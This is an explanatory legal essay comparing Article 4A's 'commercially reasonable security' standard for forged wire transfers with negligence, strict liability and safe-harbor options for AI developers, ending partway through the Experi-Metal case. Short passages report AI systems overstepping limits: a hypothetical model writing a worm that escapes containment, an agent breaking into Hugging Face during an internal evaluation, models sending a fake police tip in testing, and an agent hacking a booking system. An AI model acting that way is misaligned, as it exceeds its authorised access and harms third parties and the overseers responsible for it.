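# Commercially reasonable security as a liability standard for AI developers

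## Negligence, safe harbors and what "security" means for an AI developer

Commercially reasonable security is a test from Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the article that governs wire and similar transfers between businesses and banks in the US. The test helps decide who loses the money when a fraudster forges a payment order (an instruction to a bank to pay someone). If the bank followed a security procedure agreed with its customer, and a judge finds that procedure commercially reasonable, the bank can leave the loss with the customer.

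AI law has no equivalent rule for cases where a developer, meaning a company that trains an AI model and releases it or runs it itself, follows a security procedure recognized in the field and harm happens anyway. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, describes a similar hypothetical case. Researchers testing what a new model can do prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the company's containment measures and damages property on millions of machines. The company in the paper's example may have been careless, but even if its containment had matched what every competitor used, either the developer or the owners of the machines would have to bear the loss. The owners are third parties with no contract with the developer, so they never agreed to any security procedure.

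For now, US courts would decide such a case mainly under state tort law, the largely judge-made rules that let injured people sue for compensation. In the 2026 law review article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan calls advance regulation of the most capable models "anemic" and expects tort law to govern them until that changes. The Trump administration is content with this. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks both argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Eastland also found few precedents on how careful a developer has to be.

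### The four elements of negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The person suing must prove that each of four elements is more likely than not: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage.

The duty requirement seldom blocks a negligence claim, because modern courts tend to treat everyone as owing a general duty not to create unreasonable risks for others. The exception that matters for AI, as the legal scholar Bryan Choi explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), is that a defendant ordinarily has no duty to stop someone else from doing harm unless it had custody of that person or had itself increased the danger.

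The developer's security procedure matters most to the second element, breach. The standard of care is what a reasonably prudent person in the defendant's position would have done, and a jury normally decides whether the defendant met it. Ignorance of a commonly used technique is no excuse, but Choi would not expect a developer to adopt research so new that practitioners have yet to establish it. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing fault in AI systems, applies the standard of a prudent expert and treats design choices, such as robust or brittle safeguards and the presence of human oversight, as evidence of whether the developer met it. Ramakrishnan would go further and let a case reach the jury when a model behaves much as a human criminal would, even if the victim has no other evidence of breach. The developer could still show the jury its security procedure, but the procedure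 alone would not keep the case from the jury.

Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct and that it was not too remote or unforeseeable. A developer could contest the first requirement by arguing that no additional safeguard would have stopped the worm, and the second by pointing to the thief, the malicious user or the model's unpredictable behavior. Choi finds the unpredictability argument weak, because releasing a volatile system without proper controls is itself the fault, and the exact manner of injury does not matter if its general kind was foreseeable. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that general foreseeability helps establish a duty, but objects that it does not settle how to divide the blame when a developer, a business customer and a user have all shaped what an agent did.

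The damage element of negligence usually requires bodily injury or harm to property. Courts often dismiss claims for purely economic loss because they think businesses can allocate such losses by contract, though data-breach cases have become an exception. This limit could matter a good deal for AI agents, since an agent could empty an account or disrupt a business without injuring anyone or damaging property. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts widen the duty to cover economic and emotional injury where the model's conduct closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

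### How much care is enough

The best-known attempt to make "reasonable" precise comes from a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York harbor and struck a tanker, whose propeller holed her. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had left the evening before and nobody on board saw the leak. The judge, Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), wrote that an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Care is lacking when

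B < P × L.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to pay $150,000 a year for a system that monitors its agents during testing. Without it, there is a 2 percent chance each year of an escape that does $20 million of damage, so the expected annual loss (P × L) is $400,000. If the monitor would prevent every escape, going without it is negligent, because the expected loss exceeds the $150,000 burden. If it would catch only a quarter of escapes, it would avert $100,000 of expected loss, less than it costs, and a careful developer could do without it.

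Hand put no numbers into the formula and offered it only to bring the idea "into relief". The court held only that, in a crowded wartime harbor with barges constantly on the move, the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. The owner still recovered two thirds of its loss from the sinking. For a developer, the difficulty is estimating P, the probability of harm. Nobody has a long record of agent escapes to estimate it from, and each new model changes both the probability and the size of the loss.

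A developer without reliable figures will naturally look at what its competitors do, but Hand had held fifteen years earlier that following common practice is not a complete defense. In March 1928 two tugs, each towing three coal barges up the Atlantic coast, ran into a gale off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning the previous evening, but the tugs' radios, which were the masters' own, were not working. Most tug companies did not supply radios, though one line did. In *The Tj Hooper*, Hand (1932) held the tugs liable, noting that a good radio was cheap, fairly reliable and the only source of that warning. He accepted that common practice usually matches reasonable prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

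The case did not strictly require so broad a statement, because some tugs had radios and others did not, so there was no settled custom to overrule. Later courts nonetheless cite the case for it. In 2023, a federal court in Wisconsin cited the opinion in a suit against the equipment maker Caterpillar, noting that industry norms may fall short of reasonable prudence.

According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and they usually regard compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. A developer that follows the recognized procedure therefore has a good argument against liability, but no guarantee of avoiding it.

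Medicine and law are the main exceptions. Doctors and lawyers must meet the customary standard of their profession, and following a respectable minority school counts as due care. Choi thinks this "customary care" arguably suits AI better because practices are changing quickly and experts disagree. The proposal would give a developer's adherence to common practice far more weight than Hand allowed. But it presupposes that a custom exists, and Choi acknowledges that early AI standards are vague. For example, the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment" and describes a lack of agreement on how to measure the risks.

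### Strict liability

Under strict liability a defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was, so the plaintiff does not have to prove breach. The developer that sensibly declined the weak monitor would pay the full $20 million after an escape, and so would a developer that had bought every monitor on the market.

US courts apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. They consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how valuable it is to society. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but courts rarely add to the list and typically do not hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control. On that reasoning, the worm that escapes from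 an internal test is a better candidate for strict liability than a released model in a customer's hands. Products liability, the law on defective goods, is nominally strict, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how it has moved toward negligence, since a victim who blames a product's design must now show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Courts have also not settled whether software is a "product". Ryan Calo, a law professor interviewed by Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see the technology as socially useful.

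Commentators disagree about whether developers should be liable only when they fail to take reasonable care. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues for strict liability because some risk remains after every precaution. If no amount of care makes an advanced model safe for other people's computers, a negligence standard will leave some victims uncompensated. Donald Hawthorne, a practicing lawyer, raises the same doubt in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, because it takes better account of the benefits that a general-purpose model brings to people other than its maker. Choi adds that strict liability pushes companies to use what they know about preventing harm, which helps only if they know how to prevent it. The disagreement has reached Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push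 leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, describes a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, and a House draft from Lori Trahan that would make them liable even if they took reasonable care.

### What a safe harbor can promise

A safe harbor protects a defendant from some or all liability if it met stated conditions. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, some state proposals would offer one to companies that follow risk-management practices. The term covers protections that range from almost none to complete. The table lists the forms from weakest to strongest, by how much of the victim's claim for compensation survives once the developer has met the conditions.

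| Form | Effect for the developer | What remains for the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | The jury may count compliance in its favor | The whole claim, including the argument that the standard was too low |
| Bar on punitive damages only | No extra damages meant as punishment | Full compensation, if the victim proves negligence |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes that the developer took reasonable care | Compensation, if the victim disproves the assumption |
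| Affirmative defense | The claim fails if the developer pleads and proves that it met the conditions | A challenge to whether it really met them |
| Full immunity | No liability for the protected conduct | Nothing, unless the claim falls outside the immunity |

The bar on punitive damages is hard to place on the scale because it limits how much a losing developer pays but doesn't affect whether it loses. A company that fears a huge punitive award might value the bar more than a presumption that could be overturned by a good expert witness.

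Ordinary negligence law already provides the weakest form of safe harbor. Choi describes compliance with a sound standard as persuasive evidence of reasonable care, though never automatic proof. Under a presumption of reasonable care, a victim can still argue, as in *Hooper*, that the entire industry had lagged, but bears the burden of proving it. A complete affirmative defense rules out that argument once the developer proves compliance, even if a better precaution was cheap and available. Whoever writes the conditions therefore in effect decides the question that Hand reserved for the courts. Article 4A protects banks in much this way, but a judge also reviews the security procedure. Immunity need not depend on care at all. The familiar example is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars suits that treat online services as the publisher of what their users post, though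 it may well not cover text that an AI system generates.

### Three duties called security

Every safe harbor must describe the conduct that earns it, and "reasonable security" is too vague a description for an AI developer. The phrase can refer to at least three duties, and performing one well is poor evidence of performing the others well. A company may protect its servers very well and still give an AI agent it is testing unrestricted internet access.

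An AI developer's duty to protect against theft is the one that most resembles a bank's. Outsiders may try to steal its users' data or its model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Users usually have a contract with the developer, so the two sides could in principle agree on a security procedure, as a bank and its customer do. This approach is harder to apply to stolen weights, because whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards and harm people who may have had no dealings with the developer.

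Preventing misuse is a different task, because the person responsible may be a genuine, paying user. A security procedure under Article 4A checks whether an order really comes from the customer, but here the request can be dangerous even when the customer's identity is certain. One pending suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's response that it had no means of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack. Courts may well divide over these arguments about foreseeability and duty. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that states have already split on whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings, and that some courts have shielded manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable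 misuse.

The third duty, containment, concerns the developer's own agents. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that five days later OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, had done it during an internal evaluation. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. Agents can also cause harm after release. Axios reports that a man in Australia asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. Because a user gave that instruction, a court could divide the blame. In an internal test, the developer chooses the task, the tools and the barriers,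 and there is no thief or customer to share the blame.

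## How Article 4A decides who bears a forged payment

The thief who forges a payment has usually vanished with the money, leaving the bank and its customer to dispute who bears the loss, though neither may have been careless. Under ordinary negligence law, a jury would judge how careful the bank had been. The drafters of Article 4A instead chose "precise and detailed rules", according to the University at Buffalo School of Law's *Bank Liability for Fraudulent Wire Transfers*, and those rules work as a series of questions.

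Suppose a thief, posing as a machine-parts distributor, orders the distributor's bank to wire $100,000 to an account the thief controls. The bank carries out the order and takes the money from the distributor's account. A week later the distributor notices and demands a refund. The table lists, in order, the questions that decide who bears the loss. If the answer to a question is not the one shown, the next row applies. If no row settles the matter, the distributor bears the whole loss.

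| Question | Answer that settles it | Who loses the $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the distributor authorize the order? | Yes | Distributor |
| Had the bank and the distributor agreed a security procedure? | No | Bank |
| Was the procedure commercially reasonable? | No | Bank |
| Can the bank prove good faith and compliance? | No | Bank |
| Can the distributor prove that the breach came neither from its own people nor from a source it controlled? | Yes | Bank |
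| Had the bank agreed to take some or all of the loss anyway? | Yes | Bank, for the agreed share |

### Authorized orders

Under section 4A-202(a), an order is the customer's own if the customer authorized it or is bound by it under agency law, the rules on when one person's acts bind another. If the distributor's finance director had the power to make payments and sent the order, the distributor bears the $100,000. Under the section's wording, this holds even if a fake invoice tricked the director, because the director still authorized the payment. Agency law can also bind a company through its silence. If the distributor knew that an impostor was claiming to act for it and could easily have warned the bank but said nothing, a court may bar it from denying the impostor's authority.

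Agency law suits a letter signed by a company officer, but the drafters thought it a poor fit for electronic orders, because a bank employee sees only a message on a screen and cannot tell who sent it. They explained this in the official comments, printed alongside the statute in the South Carolina Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (1995), and added that banks in the wire business treat an order as the customer's if it passes an agreed test. Section 4A-202(b) makes that practice law, so a properly verified order binds the customer "whether or not authorized".

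The same approach covers a genuine order that a thief has altered, so the remaining questions would be the same if the distributor had ordered $100,000 for a supplier and the thief had changed the recipient while the order was in transit.

### What counts as a security procedure

The agreed procedure can check that an order is really the customer's and can also catch errors in it. It might use passwords, encryption or a callback, in which the bank phones the customer before paying. Because the bank and customer must agree on the procedure, checks that a bank runs on its own initiative do not qualify, however good they are. If the bank had only fraud-detection software that its agreement with the distributor did not cover, it could not rely on section 4A-202(b) and would have to refund the $100,000. Comparing a signature with a specimen on file is not enough by itself.

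### Commercial reasonableness

The next question is whether the agreed procedure was commercially reasonable. Section 4A-202(c) gives the judge four factors to consider:

- what the customer told the bank it wanted;
- what the bank knew about the customer, including how large and how frequent its usual orders were, and of what type;
- which other procedures the bank offered;
- which procedures similar banks and customers generally use.

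For the distributor, the second factor could matter most. If it normally sends a few orders of about $5,000 a month, a password may be reasonable protection. If it regularly wires $100,000, the judge may expect something stronger. The drafters reasoned much as Hand did when he weighed the burden of a precaution against the expected loss. They noted that verification costs money, and that a state-of-the-art system may be worth buying for a customer with many large orders but not for one with a few small ones. They also expected more of a large city bank than of a small country one.

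A security procedure does not fail the standard "simply because another procedure might have been better", or because the judge would have chosen a stricter one. But it should fail if it falls below the prevailing standards of good banking practice. The drafters did not say that meeting those standards is always enough, and general use is only one of the four factors. A judge could therefore in principle find common practice inadequate, as Hand did in *Hooper*, though the comments encourage this much less than Hand's opinion does.

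Commercial reasonableness is a question of law, so a judge decides it rather than a jury. The drafters expected security procedures to become standardized and wanted banks to be able to predict the level of security a court would require. Federal appeals courts have since applied the test to online thefts in *Patco* and *Choice Escrow*, with opposite results. Whether the bank followed the procedure remains a question of fact.

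### When the customer refuses a better procedure

A customer may find the safer procedure too slow or expensive. Suppose the bank offers the distributor a system in which one employee enters each payment and a second approves it, but the distributor prefers a single password. A thief later uses that password to send the $100,000 order.

Under section 4A-202(c), the password counts as commercially reasonable if the distributor refused a procedure that was commercially reasonable for it and expressly agreed in writing to be bound by orders the bank accepted in compliance with the password procedure. The judge then does not need to decide whether a single password would have passed the test on its own. This gives the bank a strong incentive to make a proper offer and record the refusal, since neither an offer of an equally weak procedure nor an oral refusal would protect it. According to the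 comments, the bank does not act in bad faith by accepting the customer's choice, provided the customer knows the risk.

The refusal settles only whether the password procedure was commercially reasonable. The bank must still follow that procedure and act in good faith, and the distributor can still try to prove that the breach came from the bank's side.

### Good faith and compliance

Here the statute requires the bank to prove that it accepted the order in good faith and complied with the security procedure. If the procedure called for a callback on any order above $25,000 and the employee skipped it, the bank refunds the $100,000. It cannot blame the employee, because it is responsible for what its employees do.

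The bank must also prove that it obeyed any written restrictions on accepting orders. The distributor might have given it a list of approved recipients or set a limit of $50,000 per payment. The forged order would have broken either restriction, so the distributor would get its money back even if the thief had the right password. The bank can ignore an instruction that contradicts a written agreement with the customer or arrives too late to act on.

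Good faith means keeping to reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing, "not the absence of negligence", as the drafters explain in comments revised in 2022 and reproduced in the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment to LD 91* (2024). The bank therefore has no duty to investigate suspicious activity beyond what it has agreed to do. It could accept the forged order even if the order arrived at 3 a.m. and sent the money to a country where the distributor had never done business, provided that the order passed the agreed checks and no restriction applied.

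The result can change if the bank already knows about a security problem. Suppose the distributor's bookkeeper had phoned the day before to report hackers in the company's network. If the bank then paid without any assurance that the problem was fixed, it might not be acting in good faith, in which case it would have to refund the $100,000.

### Where the thief got in

Suppose the bank has met every requirement so far. The distributor then bears the loss unless it can shift it back to the bank under section 4A-203(a)(2). To do that, it must prove that the breach was not caused by either of two kinds of people. The first is anyone it ever entrusted with duties relating to its payment orders or the security procedure, such as a former bookkeeper. The second is anyone who got into its transmitting equipment, or who obtained, from a source the distributor controlled, information that helped to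 breach the procedure.

The rule is based on the idea that a thief usually cannot pass a good security procedure without confidential information, which must come from either the customer's side or the bank's. If the thief bribed a bank employee for the codes, and the distributor can prove it, the bank bears the $100,000. If the thief planted malware on the distributor's laptop, the distributor bears it, even if its computer security was excellent, because the section applies "regardless of how the information was obtained or whether the customer was at fault". Once the bank has met its obligations, the customer is therefore close to strictly liable for breaches of its own systems.

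The distributor has to prove a negative, which is hard. The drafters thought this was manageable because a large theft leads to a criminal investigation and an internal one at the bank, and the customer can use the evidence from both. This reasoning is more convincing for a theft of many millions than for one of $100,000. If investigators never find out how the thief got the password, the distributor has not met its burden and loses the money.

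### The refund

When the bank bears the loss, section 4A-204 requires it to refund the payment with interest from the date it received the money. If the bank refunds the distributor after 60 days, at an assumed rate of 5 percent a year, it owes the $100,000 plus about $820 in interest.

The customer must use ordinary care to spot the unauthorized order and report it within a reasonable time, no more than 90 days after the bank notifies the customer of the payment or debit. The official comment in LegalFix's *Section 28:4A-204* notes that a customer should usually notice a wholly unauthorized order for $1 million well before then, but may need longer if a thief changed only the recipient's name.

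A customer that misses the deadline loses only interest. If the distributor ignored its statements and alerted the bank after four months, it would lose four months of interest but still recover the $100,000. The drafters did not want a late report to shift the loss itself, so the bank cannot reclaim the principal by arguing that the customer was negligent in checking its account.

### What the drafters wanted to encourage

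The drafters assumed that commercially reasonable procedures are the best way to prevent losses from forged orders, and they divided the risk to give both banks and customers a reason to help prevent these losses. Banks must offer the procedures because they generally decide which ones are available and can best judge how well they work. A bank that offers no commercially reasonable procedure "acts at its peril" when it accepts an order that might be forged. Customers must supervise their employees and protect their codes and equipment.

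According to the comments, the aim is to encourage reasonable safeguards without making banks "insurers against fraud". A bank also needs objective criteria for deciding when it can safely pay. Its employees can learn to follow an agreed procedure, but under a general duty to be careful they would have to guess about each order. The drawback is that a customer who did nothing wrong can still lose the money.

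### Limits on changing the rule by contract

Banks usually write the account agreement, so without some limit they could use it to shift the risk of forged payments to their customers. Section 4A-202(f) prevents this by barring agreements that change the parties' rights under sections 4A-202 and 4A-203, apart from the exceptions those sections allow. A clause making the distributor responsible for every order sent in its name would not protect a bank that had no reasonable procedure. The bank can shift the risk in a similar way only through the refusal rule, which requires it to offer a reasonable procedure first.

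Under section 4A-203(a)(1), however, the bank may agree in writing to absorb some or all of the losses that would otherwise fall on the customer. If the bank had agreed to split the loss equally, it would refund the distributor $50,000. The rules of a funds-transfer system, such as a network that links banks, can also divide losses differently between participating banks, but they cannot change the rights of a customer that is not a participating bank.

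### Negligence claims and consumer transfers

A distributor that loses under Article 4A might sue the bank for negligence instead, arguing that any careful clerk would have questioned the order, but that claim will generally fail. The drafters meant the article to be the exclusive means of settling the parties' rights in the situations it covers. The Buffalo law school's guide, citing the 2023 federal decision *123RF v. HSBC*, explains that New York's version therefore generally displaces common-law claims for negligence and even gross negligence, and usually separate contract claims as well.

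A bank that meets the conditions therefore avoids a negligence claim, while an AI developer that follows a recognized procedure only has a good argument against one. In return, a bank that doesn't meet the conditions must refund the customer even if nobody proves it was careless.

Article 4A generally does not apply to a transfer if the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act governs any part of it (section 4A-108, D.C. Law Library, *Relationship to Electronic Fund Transfers Act*). That Act protects consumers and leaves most of the loss from unauthorized transfers with the bank. If the thief had taken the $100,000 from the distributor's owner through a personal transfer covered by the Act, a commercially reasonable procedure would not have given the bank this defense. The boundary depends on the type of transfer as well as the type of customer. The original comments describe a payment to a consumer's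 account that travels partly by Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's wire system, and partly through an automated clearing house, which processes payments in batches. The federal Act covers only the clearing-house part, but Article 4A does not apply to any of the payment.

Some remittance transfers, which consumers use to send money abroad, fall under both Article 4A and the federal Act. The American Law Institute (2013) gives the example of a transfer that did not start electronically from a consumer's account and whose order names one person but gives another's account number. Article 4A's rule on misidentified recipients applies to such a transfer unless it conflicts with the federal Act.

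### The 2022 amendments

The definition of a security procedure was written when drafters still had magnetic tapes in mind. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Commercial Code Amendments* (2022) updated it by adding biometrics, symbols and sounds to the examples. Under the revised section 4A-201, requiring an order to come from a known email address, IP address or telephone number is not a security procedure by itself, because a thief can fake the origin of a message. The drafters accept that such a requirement might count when combined with other checks.

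The revised definition also states that a procedure may impose duties on the bank or the customer, and section 4A-202 now requires the bank to prove only that it met its own. If the procedure required the distributor to lock up a security token and an employee left it on a desk, the bank would not have to prove that the distributor had followed the rule. Another change lets a customer use an electronic record to accept the risk of a weaker procedure.

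The four factors did not change, but the drafters expanded the comments on how to apply them. A judge should assess the procedure as of when the bank processed the order, not when the parties agreed to the procedure. A password system that was reasonable in 2015 could be unreasonable for an order in 2026 because technology or banking practice had changed, or the bank had learned more about the customer. The bank has no duty to collect information about its customer, but the judge should consider whatever it does know. The drafters also wrote that fraud-detection software can be reasonable even if it misses some fraud or another system might catch more.

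These changes take effect only where a state has enacted them. Wolters Kluwer's *UCC adds Article 12 and other amendments to address emerging technologies* (2026) counted 33 states that had enacted the 2022 package by the end of 2025, with bills pending in three more. States can adopt it with variations, so their wording on security procedures may differ. New York, whose law governs many large commercial payments, has the new definition, and its amendments took effect on June 3, 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New York Emerging Technologies Amendments to the New York Uniform Commercial Code* (2026). Tennessee's governor signed its version in April, effective July 1, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*.

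The Massachusetts Legislature's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* still had the older definition of a security procedure in July 2026, and the Arizona Legislature's *Authorized and verified payment orders* still has it. That definition expressly rules out only signature comparison. If the distributor's bank had relied only on the $100,000 order coming from a familiar email address, it would have no security procedure under New York's current text. Under the older definition, the bank could at least argue that it had one, though it would still have to persuade a judge that the procedure was commercially reasonable.

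## Court rulings on commercially reasonable procedures

Article 4A does not assign weights to the four factors that decide whether a security procedure was commercially reasonable, so courts have worked out what they mean in practice. In most of the leading cases, a thief tricks one employee of a small or mid-sized company, or infects that person's computer, and then passes all of the bank's checks. The customer argues that the checks were too weak or that the bank should have noticed something odd.

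### Unread risk scores at Ocean Bank

Patco Construction, a small building company in Sanford, Maine, used online banking mainly to pay its staff. Its payroll payments always went out on Fridays, from computers in its own office and a single internet address, and the largest was $36,634.74. *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), a ruling by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes how Ocean Bank protected these payments.

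In 2005, a council of US bank regulators advised banks not to rely on passwords alone for high-risk transactions. Ocean Bank responded by buying its software supplier's "Premium" security package, which gave each login and transaction a risk score from 0 to 1,000 based on the device, location, timing and amount. A score above 750 triggered "challenge questions", whose answers the customer had chosen in advance. The bank could also require the questions for any transaction above a set dollar amount, whatever its score. Ocean Bank first set the amount at $100,000, but cut it to $1 in June 2008, hoping to catch low-value fraud. From then on, Patco's employees had to answer the questions for every payment.

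In May 2009, thieves logged in with one employee's ID, password and correct answers to security questions, and sent $56,594 to people Patco had never paid. Patco's risk scores usually ranged from 10 to 214, but this order scored 790. Nobody at the bank looked at the score or phoned Patco. Over the following week, the thieves sent five more orders, each for more than $90,000. Patco learned of the theft only on the sixth evening, when one of its owners received a notice in the mail about some returned transfers. The six orders totaled $588,851.26. The bank blocked or recovered $243,406.83, leaving Patco with a loss of $345,444.43.

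The trial court found the bank's procedure commercially reasonable and ruled for the bank without a trial. The First Circuit reversed. Chief Judge Lynch reasoned that the $1 threshold had exposed Patco to keyloggers, malicious programs that record typing, because every payment gave them another chance to capture the answers to its challenge questions. The threshold had also made the risk scores useless, since an order that scored 790 led to the same questions as an ordinary payroll run. The company behind the authentication system had warned as early as 2005 against relying on frequent challenge questions as the only backup to a password.

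Ocean Bank argued that it had taken Patco's circumstances into account by building a profile of its habits. The court found that the bank did nothing with the profile, and that applying the same $1 threshold to every commercial customer was a "one-size-fits-all" approach that Article 4A does not permit. It reasoned that a customer making regular, large transfers faced increased risk and needed stronger protection elsewhere in the system.

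The court also compared Ocean Bank with its peers. By May 2009, many New England community banks were issuing tokens, small devices that generate one-time passwords. Banks without tokens commonly had staff review suspicious transactions or check them with the customer. Patco's expert testified that all her other clients with the same security package had added manual review or some other safeguard. Ocean Bank had already experienced at least two similar frauds. The court faulted the bank for these "collective failures taken as a whole", not for any single one.

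Ocean Bank had already bought a system that produced warnings and needed only someone to read them, whereas the tugs in *Hooper* had no working radio. Because other banks did more, the First Circuit did not have to decide whether a court could find a procedure commercially unreasonable when most of the industry used it.

The court sent the case back without awarding Patco its money, and left open whether a customer has duties of its own when the bank's procedure is unreasonable. The parties still disagreed about whether the bank had told Patco that it could receive email alerts, and about what had caused the theft. A scan by Patco's consultant had found a remnant of password-stealing malware but deleted the file that might have shown what the malware captured. The court upheld the dismissal of Patco's negligence claim because Article 4A already sets the standard of care. It revived the claims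 for breach of contract and fiduciary duty because a bank can take on higher duties than the statute imposes. It also suggested that the two sides settle.

### A customer that declined dual control

Choice Escrow and Land Title, a Missouri company, holds buyers' money until property sales close. It banked with BancorpSouth, which required passwords and software that recognized each employee's computer. The bank also offered dual control, which requires a second employee to approve each payment from a separate login, and a cap on daily wires. Choice declined both and signed a waiver acknowledging the risk of going without dual control.

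According to the Eighth Circuit's opinion in *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), a Choice director forwarded the bank a warning in November 2009 about phishing, in which fake emails trick people into installing a virus or giving up their passwords. He asked whether the bank could limit wires to foreign banks. A bank employee replied that it could not stop only foreign wires and again recommended dual control. The director declined because one colleague was often alone in the office. Four months later, a thief infected a Choice employee's computer, copied the computer's characteristics and the employee's password, and wired $440,000 to Cyprus. Attempts to recover the money failed.

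Choice argued that no procedure could be commercially reasonable unless a person reviewed each order for irregularities. The court disagreed. Under the statute, a judge considers the size, type and frequency of a customer's usual orders when assessing the procedure as a whole, but the bank does not have to check every order against them. BancorpSouth had about 400,000 checking customers, and one of its executives testified that reviewing all their wires would be impracticable. Choice's own expert conceded that dual control could be commercially reasonable in the circumstances.

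Both sides accepted the regulators' 2005 guidance as a source of standards, and BancorpSouth met it by requiring a password and a recognized computer. But the court considered that by 2010 thieves could imitate a customer's computer, so a system that met the guidance might no longer have been adequate. It found the bank's procedures commercially reasonable because the bank had also offered dual control, which would have forced the thief to steal a second employee's credentials. Under the ruling, a bank gets credit for keeping up with new methods of attack, but the court did not decide whether a bank that had only followed the five-year-old guidance would have lost.

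The court then considered whether dual control suited Choice. The colleague who was often alone in the office was not an authorized user of the system, so she could not have sent a wire with or without dual control. The two authorized employees both worked full time and did not have to approve a payment at the same moment, and Choice could have authorized more people. The court concluded that Choice had knowingly taken the risk of a weaker procedure because it was more convenient.

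The bank also had to prove good faith and compliance with the customer's instructions. Choice pointed out that the order's memo line mentioned equipment, which an escrow company has little reason to buy. The court thought this too slight a clue for employees whose only job was to route orders that had already passed the checks. It added that good faith mainly governs the parts of a transfer left to the bank's discretion, so a bank that automates more of the process under an agreed procedure has less to prove on this point. The director's email about foreign wires did not count as an instruction because he was asking a question. The court also revived the bank's claim that Choice should pay its legal fees under their agreement.

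A case note titled *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), on the website of the law firm that represented Patco, contrasts the two appeals court rulings. Lawyers generally saw *Patco* as adding to banks' burden and *Choice Escrow* as potentially helping them. The facts explain much of the difference, although the Eighth Circuit also said that a bank may use one versatile procedure for most of its customers, while the First Circuit had criticized one-size-fits-all security. Choice's wires followed no pattern and ranged from a few thousand dollars to a few hundred thousand, so the fraudulent $440,000 order did not stand out as the fraudulent orders on Patco's account did. BancorpSouth had also twice recommended a safeguard that would probably have stopped the theft, whereas Ocean Bank had increased Patco's risk without offering anything stronger.

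### Good faith in *Experi-Metal*

A bank can also lose after a judge has approved its procedure. Experi-Metal, a Michigan company, banked online with Comerica. Users logged in with an ID, a PIN and a six-digit token code that changed every 60 seconds. In *Experi-Metal Inc v. Comerica Bank* (E.D. Mich. 2010), Judge Patrick Duggan held this procedure commercially reasonable because Experi-Metal had agreed in its contracts with the bank that it was. He disregarded an expert's contrary opinion, reasoning that outside evidence could not contradict the contracts.

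If a signature on the bank's standard form settles whether a security procedure is commercially reasonable, the judge has nothing left to assess. That result is hard to reconcile with section 4A-202(f), which generally stops a bank from contracting out of the test. Patco's agreement stated that use of its password authenticated every transaction, but the First Circuit still examined the security system.

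Duggan also rejected Comerica's attempt to use the refusal rule. Comerica had offered to require a second person's approval for wires, and Experi-Metal had not taken up the offer. Duggan regarded the approval as an optional feature of a procedure, and Comerica had offered it years earlier, when it used a different login system. In *Choice Escrow*, by contrast, both parties accepted that dual control was a security procedure.

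The remaining issue, good faith, went to trial. The Eastern District of Michigan's *Experi-Metal Inc v. Comerica Bank* (2011) describes the theft in detail. On January 21, 2009, Comerica learned that someone was sending its customers phishing emails. At about 7:35 the next morning, Experi-Metal's controller followed a link in one and typed his login details into a fake website. By 2:02 p.m. the thief had sent 93 wires worth $1,901,269, mostly to countries such as Russia and Estonia. (The judge's conclusion gives the number of wires as 97.) Experi-Metal had made only two wires in the previous two years.

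The company did not have $1.9 million in the account. The thief moved money in from the company's other accounts, including $5 million from an employee savings account that normally held nothing, and the bank allowed the overdraft. At about 11:30 a.m. J.P. Morgan Chase phoned Comerica to report suspicious transfers. Comerica called the company, which confirmed the fraud, and then disabled the company's logins at 12:25 p.m. But this did not disconnect anyone already logged in, and the thief kept sending wires until the bank ended the session at 2:05 p.m. Comerica stopped or recovered all but one of the last 15 wires. It failed to recover $561,399 of the total.

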